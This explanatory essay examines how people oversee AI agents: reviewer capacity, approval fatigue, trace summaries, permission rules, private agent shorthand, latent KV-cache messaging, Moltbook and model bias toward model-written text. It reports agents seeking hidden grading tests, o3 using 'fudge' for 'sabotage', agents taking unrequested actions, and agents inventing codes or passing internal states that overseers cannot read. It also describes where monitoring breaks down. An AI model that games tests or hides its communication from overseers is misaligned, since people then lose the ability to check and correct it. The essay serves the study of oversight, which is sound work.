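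Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first works alone. Adding 1 for the first robot gives the total the person can manage.

Suppose that each agent works for 360 seconds and then raises a request that takes a reviewer 40 seconds to judge. Each agent then raises a request every 400 seconds, so she can serve ten agents. If she has thirty and still spends 40 seconds on each request, she needs 1,200 seconds to get through them all, and each agent spends 800 of those seconds waiting. The thirty agents then get no more done than ten would. To keep all thirty busy, she would have to judge each request in about 13 seconds, a third of the time a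 proper judgement takes. Even a conscientious reviewer would have to choose between rushing and leaving agents idle, and an employer who bought thirty agents for their speed will probably not want them idle.

The limit of ten is optimistic, because Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that do not affect one another's work. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command, and expect the total to grow with the number of robots. If recalling what each agent was doing adds 20 seconds to every request, interaction time rises to 60 seconds and the limit falls to seven. The agents working on a shared roof also affect one another, since a concession to the top floor changes what every other delegate should accept.

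Olsen and Wood found in simulations that people left robots alone for less time than the robots could manage, stepping in early when they saw trouble or did not trust the robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Operators who trust their robots too little will manage fewer than the fan-out formula allows. Approvals add a different risk, because an approver who trusts her agents too much can appear to manage far more than the formula allows.

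Many systems already depend heavily on people's limited attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. In 68% of them, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Neglect or selective supervision?

People who use agents for months change how they supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manually approving any of its actions (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one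 stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. People who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, but once they stop approving each action, they have to step in when they see something going wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which fits this interpretation. Interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues also fit it, since people checked more important work more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports similar habits among software practitioners, some of whom set limits beforehand, follow the agent's progress or review its results afterwards.

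Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not mean that they supervise agents more effectively. Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default setting at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which any impatient user would notice. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product and may have trusted it more to begin with. Most importantly, the data do not show whether users interrupted the turns that most needed it.

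Anthropic's data on its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, raise a similar doubt. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic reasonably suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as tasks grow longer. The software that classified these actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

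Later data suggest that each reading is right about a different kind of decision. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it covers the whole task and often involves their own preferences, so they have a reason to read it and something to say about it. A permission request may show a single technical command out of context. Users can therefore supervise an agent's direction closely while hardly examining its individual steps. That may be adequate when a bad step is easy to undo, but not for the tenant whose agent follows an approved plan until the thirtieth request, which commits her to ten years of maintenance.

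Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to recover from, since users can test code, compare versions and review it before release. Anthropic notes that supervision may change more slowly, or differently, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A contract with a roofer is closer to that case than software is.

### Longer records and better summaries

People who cannot judge every step as it happens might check the record afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* using Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web and leaves a trace of its actions, explanations and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

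In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. One of nine finished attempts to order a pizza was wrong, as were five of ten attempts to compile a list of tuna recipes. In the hardest task, working out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

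Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter presentations of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" version explained the answer in text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants correctly judged 57% of answers with the flowchart, 63% with citations and 77% with the specification. They recognized only 39%, 52% and 65% of the wrong answers as wrong. They took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per answer, compared with 390 for each of the others. Each presentation had its own three questions, which may explain some of these differences.

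Participants often explained their mistakes by saying that the agent's approach seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a number, and a flowchart shows the procedure much better than it shows the misreading. Participants also accepted wrong answers because the display contained evidence, even when that evidence did not settle the question.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and images. New participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

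| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more of them. It made them slightly more accurate only because they rejected fewer correct answers. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, perhaps because it put green ticks beside requirements that the agent judged it had met. The estimates are rough because the study had so few participants, and automatic highlights and summaries might do worse than the ones the researchers prepared by hand. Still, a summary that repeats an agent's account of its work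 will repeat the agent's mistakes too. The list of assumptions was more promising, because participants used it to find choices they would have made differently.

### Fewer and better-placed gates

Another remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. Each referral uses some of the reviewer's attention, so the guard that refers more can be less safe. The paper treats oversight as a problem of allocating limited attention as well as identifying risky actions.

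The refusal rates from Anthropic's test show how this could work. Suppose that 100 requests include two dangerous ones, one early and one late. A reviewer who sees all 100 and refuses dangerous requests 17% of the time at first and 5% later will stop an average of 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22 dangerous requests. Now suppose that software sends her only 20 requests, with an 80% chance of including each dangerous one, and that she still refuses 17% of the dangerous ones she sees. She will stop an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.27. If the software has only a 60% chance of including each one, she will stop 0.20, slightly fewer than if she had seen every request. Fewer gates therefore help only if a person or program can tell fairly reliably where they belong. Even then, most dangerous requests in this example get through.

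The people who need protection may not want to choose for themselves which actions require approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Yan gave the agent 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

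The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but people with rules stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved many of the actions they could have ruled out. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. The total time people spent was not reliably lower either, once Yan counted the time needed to write the rules.

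Yan's experiment does not establish why people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the bad ones. Writing rules may have made them feel that they had already made the important decisions. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the result does not show that standing rules are harmful in general. It does suggest that a rule protects people mainly when they use it to make a decision in advance. For example, a tenant who tells her agent "never take out a loan" won't have to decide about loans later, when she may be tired, as she would if she had told it "ask me about loans."

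The figures for manual approval in Yan's experiment are much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, each with a plain-language description of what it would do, whereas Anthropic's testers saw technical commands in the middle of programming work. The comparison is loose, but like the reports of file damage, it suggests that a gate should show the consequence of an action as well as the command that causes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that users should be able to see whether an action is reversible, and to rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one action at a time.

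A designer cannot determine how many approval gates an agent needs from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Anthropic has since moved most routine approvals to software. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started by default in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to confirm actions repeatedly does not produce safe behaviour, but he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems, so they make fewer decisions, but a larger share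 of them are hard.

### Friction, breaks and practice

For those remaining decisions, Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate friction, steps that make a person think before she approves. She might record her own choice before seeing the agent's, which guards against anchoring. She might also have to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In the roof project, each tenant could rank three bids before learning which one her delegate prefers.

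Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but did not test them with agents. They cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a firm that competes for users has a reason to leave friction out. Friction also takes time. If it doubles the 40 seconds needed to judge a request, the fan-out formula gives 360 ÷ 80 + 1 = 5.5, so one person can serve five agents instead of ten. Friction is therefore practical at only a few gates, and people who meet it everywhere may learn to type any answer that lets them continue.

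It may be more effective to make failures visible. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* readily caught faults that were obvious. Software could check that the forty tenants' shares add up to $120,000, or that the guarantee in the contract matches the one in the bid, and show any mismatch in the approval request. Silent defects would, by definition, still get past the existing checks, but the checks would let a tired person concentrate on questions that need judgement.

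Deployers can also test their reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work, as Anthropic's researchers did with the dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that employers could also use this kind of monitoring to judge workers' performance. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system if its failure rate were artificially raised to keep them alert. Planted errors cause less of this distrust if deployers tell reviewers in advance to expect them and afterwards which ones they were.

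Breaks and rotation address fatigue directly. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is a good reason to limit the number of requests in one sitting, though the researchers did not test whether rest restores attention. A fresh reviewer is more attentive but knows less about what the agents have been doing, and operators in Bainbridge's control rooms took up to half an hour to acquire comparable knowledge. Organisations that rotate reviewers every hour might therefore spend much of each hour on handovers. Longer shifts with fewer requests may work better, but nobody seems to have compared the two for AI agents.

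Loss of skill needs a slower remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. This takes back some of the time that delegation saved, which individuals can rarely give up while their competitors keep delegating. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees called AI use a "tradeoff" because "others are using AI tools", and another said their coding skills were "getting rusty". Bainbridge also anticipated that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

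Practice makes sense for someone who reviews contracts every week, but few tenants will replace a roof more than once or twice. For them, the more useful proposal from Mitchell and colleagues is to choose a reviewer who suits the job and doesn't gain from approval. The retired builder could examine the technical terms before the other tenants vote, if he has no ties to any of the roofers.

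## Whether people can follow what agents say to one another

The retired builder can check a contract's terms, but he may also want to know how the agents arrived at them. Even if the manager gives him every message that the delegates and the roofers' agents exchanged, he may still be unable to follow the negotiation. There may be too many messages, the agents may have started using a shorthand of their own, or they may have exchanged internal data that was never in words.

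### Too many messages

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged the messages and file operations of coding agents in 1,902 runs, with teams of up to sixteen. For one task, they split a specification into four parts and divided them among the agents, so in a team of eight, four agents had no part to share. Those four sent 62% of all messages, about 13.7 each compared with 8.4 for the others, because they had to ask for all the information in the specification. Someone following such a run would have to read about 88 messages.

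The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the number of agents, largely because the agents all introduced themselves to one another. Growth levelled off in the largest teams, where agents began to broadcast. If the forty delegates did not broadcast and each of their 780 pairs exchanged four messages, the builder would need 13 hours to read them all at 15 seconds each.

Someone overseeing the agents could not rely on reading only the lead agent's messages, since naming one agent as coordinator did not make the others communicate mainly through it. Reading every message might not reveal a problem either. Destefanis and Aste gave eight agents one step each of a calculation, and all ten runs failed because the agents never agreed on whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in every run, so someone skimming the messages could easily assume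 they had settled the matter.

Agents can coordinate with less text. Making eight agents coordinate through shared files cut their output by about 42% on the message-heavy task, but it added work on another task where files were already enough. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that each message contain only the information later agents need to act, and leave out the sender's private reasoning. This would also give people less to read, but a tenant reading the messages would learn that the price had changed and not why.

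### Private shorthand

Agents that have to be brief may stop writing ordinary English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to save a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and apply treatments, while the other had the manual. Every character they sent used up one second, and each run had fifteen rounds.

The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had 150, and a separate channel where they could discuss earlier rounds at any length, agents running on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 often invented codes, though nobody had asked them to hide anything. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the change by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a model trained on English to predict. It averaged about 1,700 with the 150-character limit and the discussion channel, compared with 320 when agents had plenty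 of room and no discussion channel.

A glossary of past messages would not be enough to read these codes, because the agents could combine parts of a code into new expressions and still understand each other. A replacement agent could learn a code from only the messages and the actions that followed, without seeing the discussion that defined it. Even weaker models that never invented a code could learn an existing one.

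Perplexity measures how far a text is from English, not how well people understand it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, tested understanding with university students. They had models compress texts without regard for human readers, producing a mix of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and scraps of several languages. Text cut to 27.9% of its original length kept 99.5% of its meaning for a model. The students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed versions than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. The comparison used only ten texts with three questions each.

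Agents can also misread such shorthand. DeepSeek's model answered 94% of questions correctly when it read the original texts, 90% when it read versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and only 70% when it read versions compressed by Kimi. Delegates from different firms could therefore misunderstand one another in a code that no tenant could check.

Private meanings for familiar words may be harder for people to notice than strange symbols. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026 through their own message board, using a shorthand that OpenAI later translated for the public.

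### Internal states in place of text

A language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each word or piece of a word it reads, at every layer of its network. It stores them in a KV cache and uses them to produce each new word. When one agent writes to another, the sender turns its internal state into words one at a time, and the receiver builds its own internal state from those words.

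Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, removed the words. They trained a small network, the fuser, to convert the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use. At each layer where the fuser judges the addition useful,

new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The receiver then answers from the new cache. In a timing test with two very small models, communicating by text took 1,596 milliseconds, and the sender spent 1,312 of those writing its message. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds. Across the paper's tests, it was 2.5 times as fast as text on average and about 3–5% more accurate.

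Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, went further with a system called LatentMAS. Its agents all run on the same model, so they need no fuser. Each agent reasons in internal states and passes its whole cache on. Only the last one writes text, so a person can read the final answer but nothing from the earlier agents. Zou and colleagues reported accuracy up to 14.6% higher than with text, at four times the speed.

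Even researchers find it hard to tell what such agents pass on. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the sender a fact that the receiver needed to answer a four-option question, on which guessing would score 25%. They compared the receiver's answers when it got the right internal state, a state from a different question, or a state without the needed fact. They ran this test on LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache.

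| System | Right state | State from another question | State without the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS passed on the fact every time, KVComm did so only sometimes, and Cache-to-Cache never detectably did. In all three cases, an observer would have seen a receiver giving an answer. When LatentMAS receivers were given the wrong state, they chose the answer that fitted the other question about 64% of the time, so a misdirected state can mislead an agent without leaving anything for a person to read.

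Cheng and colleagues also tested LatentMAS on standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone. Across three sizes of one model, swapping in the wrong state changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues reported. A better benchmark score therefore does not show that the agents told each other anything useful. The Cache-to-Cache result covers one released version and one kind of question, so it does not show that the method's benchmark gains were illusory.

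In *Beyond tokens*, Liu (2026) reviewed eighteen such methods and concluded that text remains better where people need to oversee the exchange or where the agents belong to different organisations. Most of the methods need access to the models' internals and compatible models at both ends. The tenants' delegates come from several firms, so they are unlikely to use these methods with one another. A roofing company's own team of agents could use them, and the tenants would not find out through A2A.

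### What people saw on Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board resembling Reddit that opened in late January 2026, gave people an unusual chance to watch agents talk to one another. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. An owner adds Moltbook to OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that runs on the owner's machine, and confirms the agent's identity by email and a post on X. The agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook at regular intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat. The file tells it to check the feed and perhaps comment or post.

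Nearly all of this happened openly and in ordinary language. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring hostility to humanity and planning a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on schedule from posts that people had prompted. An agent following its heartbeat schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, then classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

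A security breach then took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts whose posts were irregularly timed. Hostile manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the restart. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's instructions suggested sharing something they had helped their human with. Li could not determine where the talk of a secret language came from.

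The timing test probably overstates human influence. Moltbook shortened the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, midway through Li's two weeks of data. An agent that posted at every check, for five days on the old schedule and five on the new, would score about 1.24 and count as human-influenced even if no person had intervened. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 99 of the 100 busiest long-lasting agents acted at irregular intervals, often seconds apart, which suggests software working in bursts. They counted comments as well as posts, so their figures are not directly comparable with Li's. Li is also inconsistent about the restart, and writes in one place that people's agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did.

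Other evidence of human involvement does not depend on timing. The breach exposed a database showing about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and it let anyone post as any agent. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all in one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

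Even where agents acted by themselves, they interacted little. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. In 85.6% of the discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. A classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts above them. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that about 1% of links went both ways in the first twelve days, when the median account was visibly active for two and a half minutes.

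Claims that Moltbook's agents had formed a society without people were overstated. People wrote the instructions, ran the comment farms and probably prompted many of the most famous posts. The agents mostly added separate remarks. This does not show that agents cannot form lasting groups, since these agents had no memory between sessions and little reason to cooperate.

Moltbook also shows that readable messages are not enough, since anyone could read the posts and many observers still misjudged who was speaking. The builder would have the same difficulty if his log did not record which of a delegate's messages a tenant had prompted, which came from a default setting and which the agent wrote on its own.

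### Two meanings of "human control"

People who followed these agents also differed on what control would mean. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared 698 discussions from two Reddit communities, r/openclaw and r/moltbook, up to 6 February 2026. Software sorted the discussions into topics, and a researcher matched each topic to a theme such as human control or reliability. Human control accounted for 54.6% of the discussion in r/openclaw and 20.1% in r/moltbook.

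Shi and DiFranzo found that in r/openclaw, people running agents on their own machines wanted permissions, spending limits and ways to undo mistakes. People in r/moltbook were more concerned with who was really speaking, whether to trust the speaker and who was responsible for what an agent said. The tenants could want both, since even with a spending cap they would not know whether an offer came from a neighbour or a neighbour's agent.

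The communities clearly differed, but the themes are rough because the comparison covered only three topics and one analyst did the matching. Reliability was the largest theme in r/moltbook, at 79%, so the emphasis on legitimacy comes more from a separate reading of that community's discussions than from the main comparison.

### Readable text, logs, summaries and limits

A rule that agents must write to one another in readable text would exclude internal states and discourage shorthand. Designers can make the rule easier to follow by not penalizing agents for every character. In the GlossoGen experiments, agents developed codes only when they had a discussion channel, where they defined their terms, so people who want to understand a code should keep the record of that channel. Training can also help. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Optima, a method that rewards agents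 for success, brevity and readability together.

*Verifiable Semantics* tests whether agents apply a term to the same events and lets them use only the terms that pass. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. The method helps tenants only if they know what the approved terms mean, but it is probably safer than decoding private codes afterwards, which the paper calls unreliable.

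*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) notes that a readable message does not necessarily explain what caused the agent's behaviour. For example, a delegate might write that it accepted the higher price to get the guarantee, when it accepted because it had used up its allotted rounds.

Logs help with this because they record what agents did as well as what they wrote. Destefanis and Aste found in their logs that agents had looked for the hidden tests that would grade their work, though nobody had told them to. When the researchers repeated key conditions in 244 runs with decoy files in place of the tests, agents still tried to access them in four fifths of the runs. The finished code would not have shown this. Logs also let the builder answer a narrow question, such as which agent first proposed ten years of maintenance, without reading for 13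 hours. But logs have gaps, and the researchers' network missed any file that an agent opened through the command line.

Summaries are the most convenient way to help people follow agents' messages, but also the easiest to get wrong. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) suggests letting large models reason in compact symbols while smaller models write a readable explanation at the end. Readers must then trust the explanation because they can't read the symbols. Reviewers of web-browsing agents accepted wrong answers more confidently when the display was tidier, and a summary of a coded negotiation would give them even less to check. A summary is more useful if each statement links to the original message, which must be in plain language for readers to check it.

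Limits on topics and time reduce what people have to follow. In September 2026 the investor Dorothy Chang held a dinner in New York for 22 founders and investors while 14 of their agents talked in a chatroom. The Indian Express reported that she gave the agents 30 minutes, banned links and allowed them to share only what their owners had permitted. She read parts of the conversation aloud, and the guests mostly agreed with the positions their agents had taken. One guest said the agents "didn't achieve anything", so the evening offers little evidence about how limits would work in a negotiation with money at stake.

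Moltbook provides better evidence that the form of a limit matters. When it capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions in that period fell by 88%. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until Moltbook made the advice a step in the heartbeat file. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum cut such posts there by 83%, but they surged after Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents. Software should therefore enforce limits on agents, and people should keep checking that the limits work.

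Tight limits on length can backfire, as they did when they led the GlossoGen agents to invent their codes. A time limit could do the same if every character uses up some of the agents' time. For the roof, the manager would do better to limit how many delegates join each discussion and which questions they may settle, and leave them room to write in full sentences.

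## How people fare when agents choose partners or share a resource

The tenants' agents have to decide which roofers to deal with before they can negotiate. Suppose two roofers offer the same work at the same price, but one wrote her own bid and the other had a language model write his. An agent comparing the two may prefer the second bid because of how it is written.

### A person's words against a model's

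AI-AI bias is the tendency of language models to choose options described by a language model over the same options described by a person. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *AI–AI bias* with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a text written by a person (the shop's description, the paper's abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary), and five language models wrote their own versions. For products, the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the shop's text, without seeing the text itself. For papers, they read everything except the abstract and had to roughly match its length. For films, they had only the title and year.

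The same five models then acted as assistants to someone buying a product, buying a film or reviewing research. Each compared the two texts for an item, once in each order, and recommended one.

A model may prefer model-written text because that text is better, rather than because the model is biased. To account for this, Laurito and colleagues gave 13 research assistants the pairs in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written one of the texts. The assistants did not know which text came from a model. The researchers counted a preference as bias only if the models showed it more often than the assistants did.

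| Item and author of the model-written text | People who chose it | Language models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, the gap between an individual model and the people ranged from 26 to 59 percentage points. It was much smaller for papers and disappeared for films described by GPT-3.5. The assistants could answer that they had no preference, so the 64% who did not choose GPT-4's product text may not all have preferred the shop's. Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a model judges something more favourably when a model wrote its description.

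The human comparison relies on only six human assistants per set, and Laurito and colleagues call the results preliminary. The journal also published a letter by Yu and colleagues that questioned how the study treated identity. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) first addressed what they saw as a possible misunderstanding about the datasets. Experts typically wrote the product descriptions and abstracts, they explained, since online sellers often hire professionals and academics take great care over abstracts. The models were therefore beating mostly expert writing on those two sets, but the small number of human judges remains a limitation.

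### A shared taste

Sellers would also want to know whether each model favors its own prose or all models favor the same kind of text. If each favors its own, sellers need a different text for every buyer's agent. If all favor the same kind, one model-written text works with every agent, and people who write their own are at a disadvantage with all of them.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, answered this from the original data. The five models both wrote and chose, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid. Each cell holds the share of trials in which one model chose another's text, or its own, over the person's. Żatuchin modelled the cell for writer *i* and chooser *j* as

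share = average + writer effect(*i*) + chooser effect(*j*) + γ (only if *i* = *j*) + error

The writer effect measures how attractive a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser effect measures how much a model favours model-written text in general. γ measures how much more a model favours its own text than these two effects predict. In a full grid, it equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

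For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%. Over all three kinds of item, the premium γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also tried all 120 possible ways of assigning a "self" chooser to each writer, and 17 of them produced a premium at least as large. The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points, but it cannot rule out one below about four. The models' shared preference was far larger. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the shop's between 77% and 95% of the time.

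Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest, but anyone can recompute the figures from public counts. If the figures hold for newer models, using delegates made by several firms would give the tenants little protection, because the delegates' preferences would not cancel out.

It is uncertain whether these findings hold for newer models. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin makes no claim about later ones. Newer research mostly covers related questions. Żatuchin cites work by Wu, Zhong and colleagues on the web content that AI search engines favour, which found that 79–84% of the rules learned were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude. This is consistent with models having similar preferences, but it does not compare people's writing with models'. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards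 Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw the past performance of both and had to choose, they generally picked the algorithm, even if it had performed worse. Asking an agent how it regards people is therefore a poor way to predict its choices.

### What a small preference costs a seller

Suppose that 1,000 homeowners each have an agent choose between the same two equally good roofers, one of whom writes her own bids while the other has a model write them. If the agents have no preference, each roofer gets 500 jobs. If they choose the model-written bid 55% of the time, the roofer who writes her own gets 450 jobs instead of 500. At a profit of $1,500 per job, she earns $75,000 less.

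A bidder would probably pay for a model to write her bids. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". It shuts out people who cannot or will not pay, and the researchers consider it unjust even to those who do, because they are paying to avoid discrimination.

The damage grows when a seller must win several comparisons in a row. Suppose an orchestrator narrows sixteen equally good bids to one by comparing them in pairs, so the winner must win four comparisons. A seller with an even chance each time wins 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of such contests. At 45% per comparison, she wins 0.45⁴, or 4.1%, so a five-point disadvantage loses her about a third of her jobs. At 23%, the highest rate at which the shops' product texts beat GPT-4's, she wins about 0.3%.

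These calculations assume that the bids differ only in wording, as was nearly true in the experiment. Real bids also differ in price, guarantee and reputation, and an agent may give those more weight than wording. The preference probably matters most when bids are otherwise close. It can still create a real gap between roofers over time, because a roofer who gets fewer jobs also collects fewer reviews, which gives an agent that reads reviews a sound reason to prefer her competitor.

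### Testing and correcting the selector

A firm that deploys agents to make selections can copy Laurito and colleagues' method and give people the same choices as the agent. The usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 60% rate and a 50% rate requires nearly 400 choices from people and as many from the agent. That is feasible for an online marketplace but not for a group of forty tenants.

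Using a human baseline also makes people's judgement the standard, and people have prejudices. The AI-AI study takes its design from experiments that tested for hiring discrimination by sending Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. Where the firm can observe results, such as which roofs leaked two years later, those results are a better standard than the preferences of people or agents.

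Another remedy is to rewrite all the options in one style before the agent compares them. Żatuchin cites research by Chen and colleagues in which this reduced language models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Those models were judging answers to questions, so the effect on bids might differ.

Reducing each bid to a list of facts would go further, much as GPT-4 did with the shops' descriptions. It would also spare the roofer the gate tax, since her prose would no longer count. But the software that makes the list would determine what counts as a fact. Her remark that she has looked after the building's gutters since 1998 may not fit any field, although the tenants might value it more than anything else in the bid. Bidders could catch some of these omissions if they checked their own lists before the agents saw them.

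Order also matters, because many models favour whichever option they see first, or second. Żatuchin found that 27 of the original test runs had recorded position. In the typical run, the model changed its choice on 40% of the items when the two texts swapped places. Across models, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. Always listing the same roofer first could therefore win or lose her the job.

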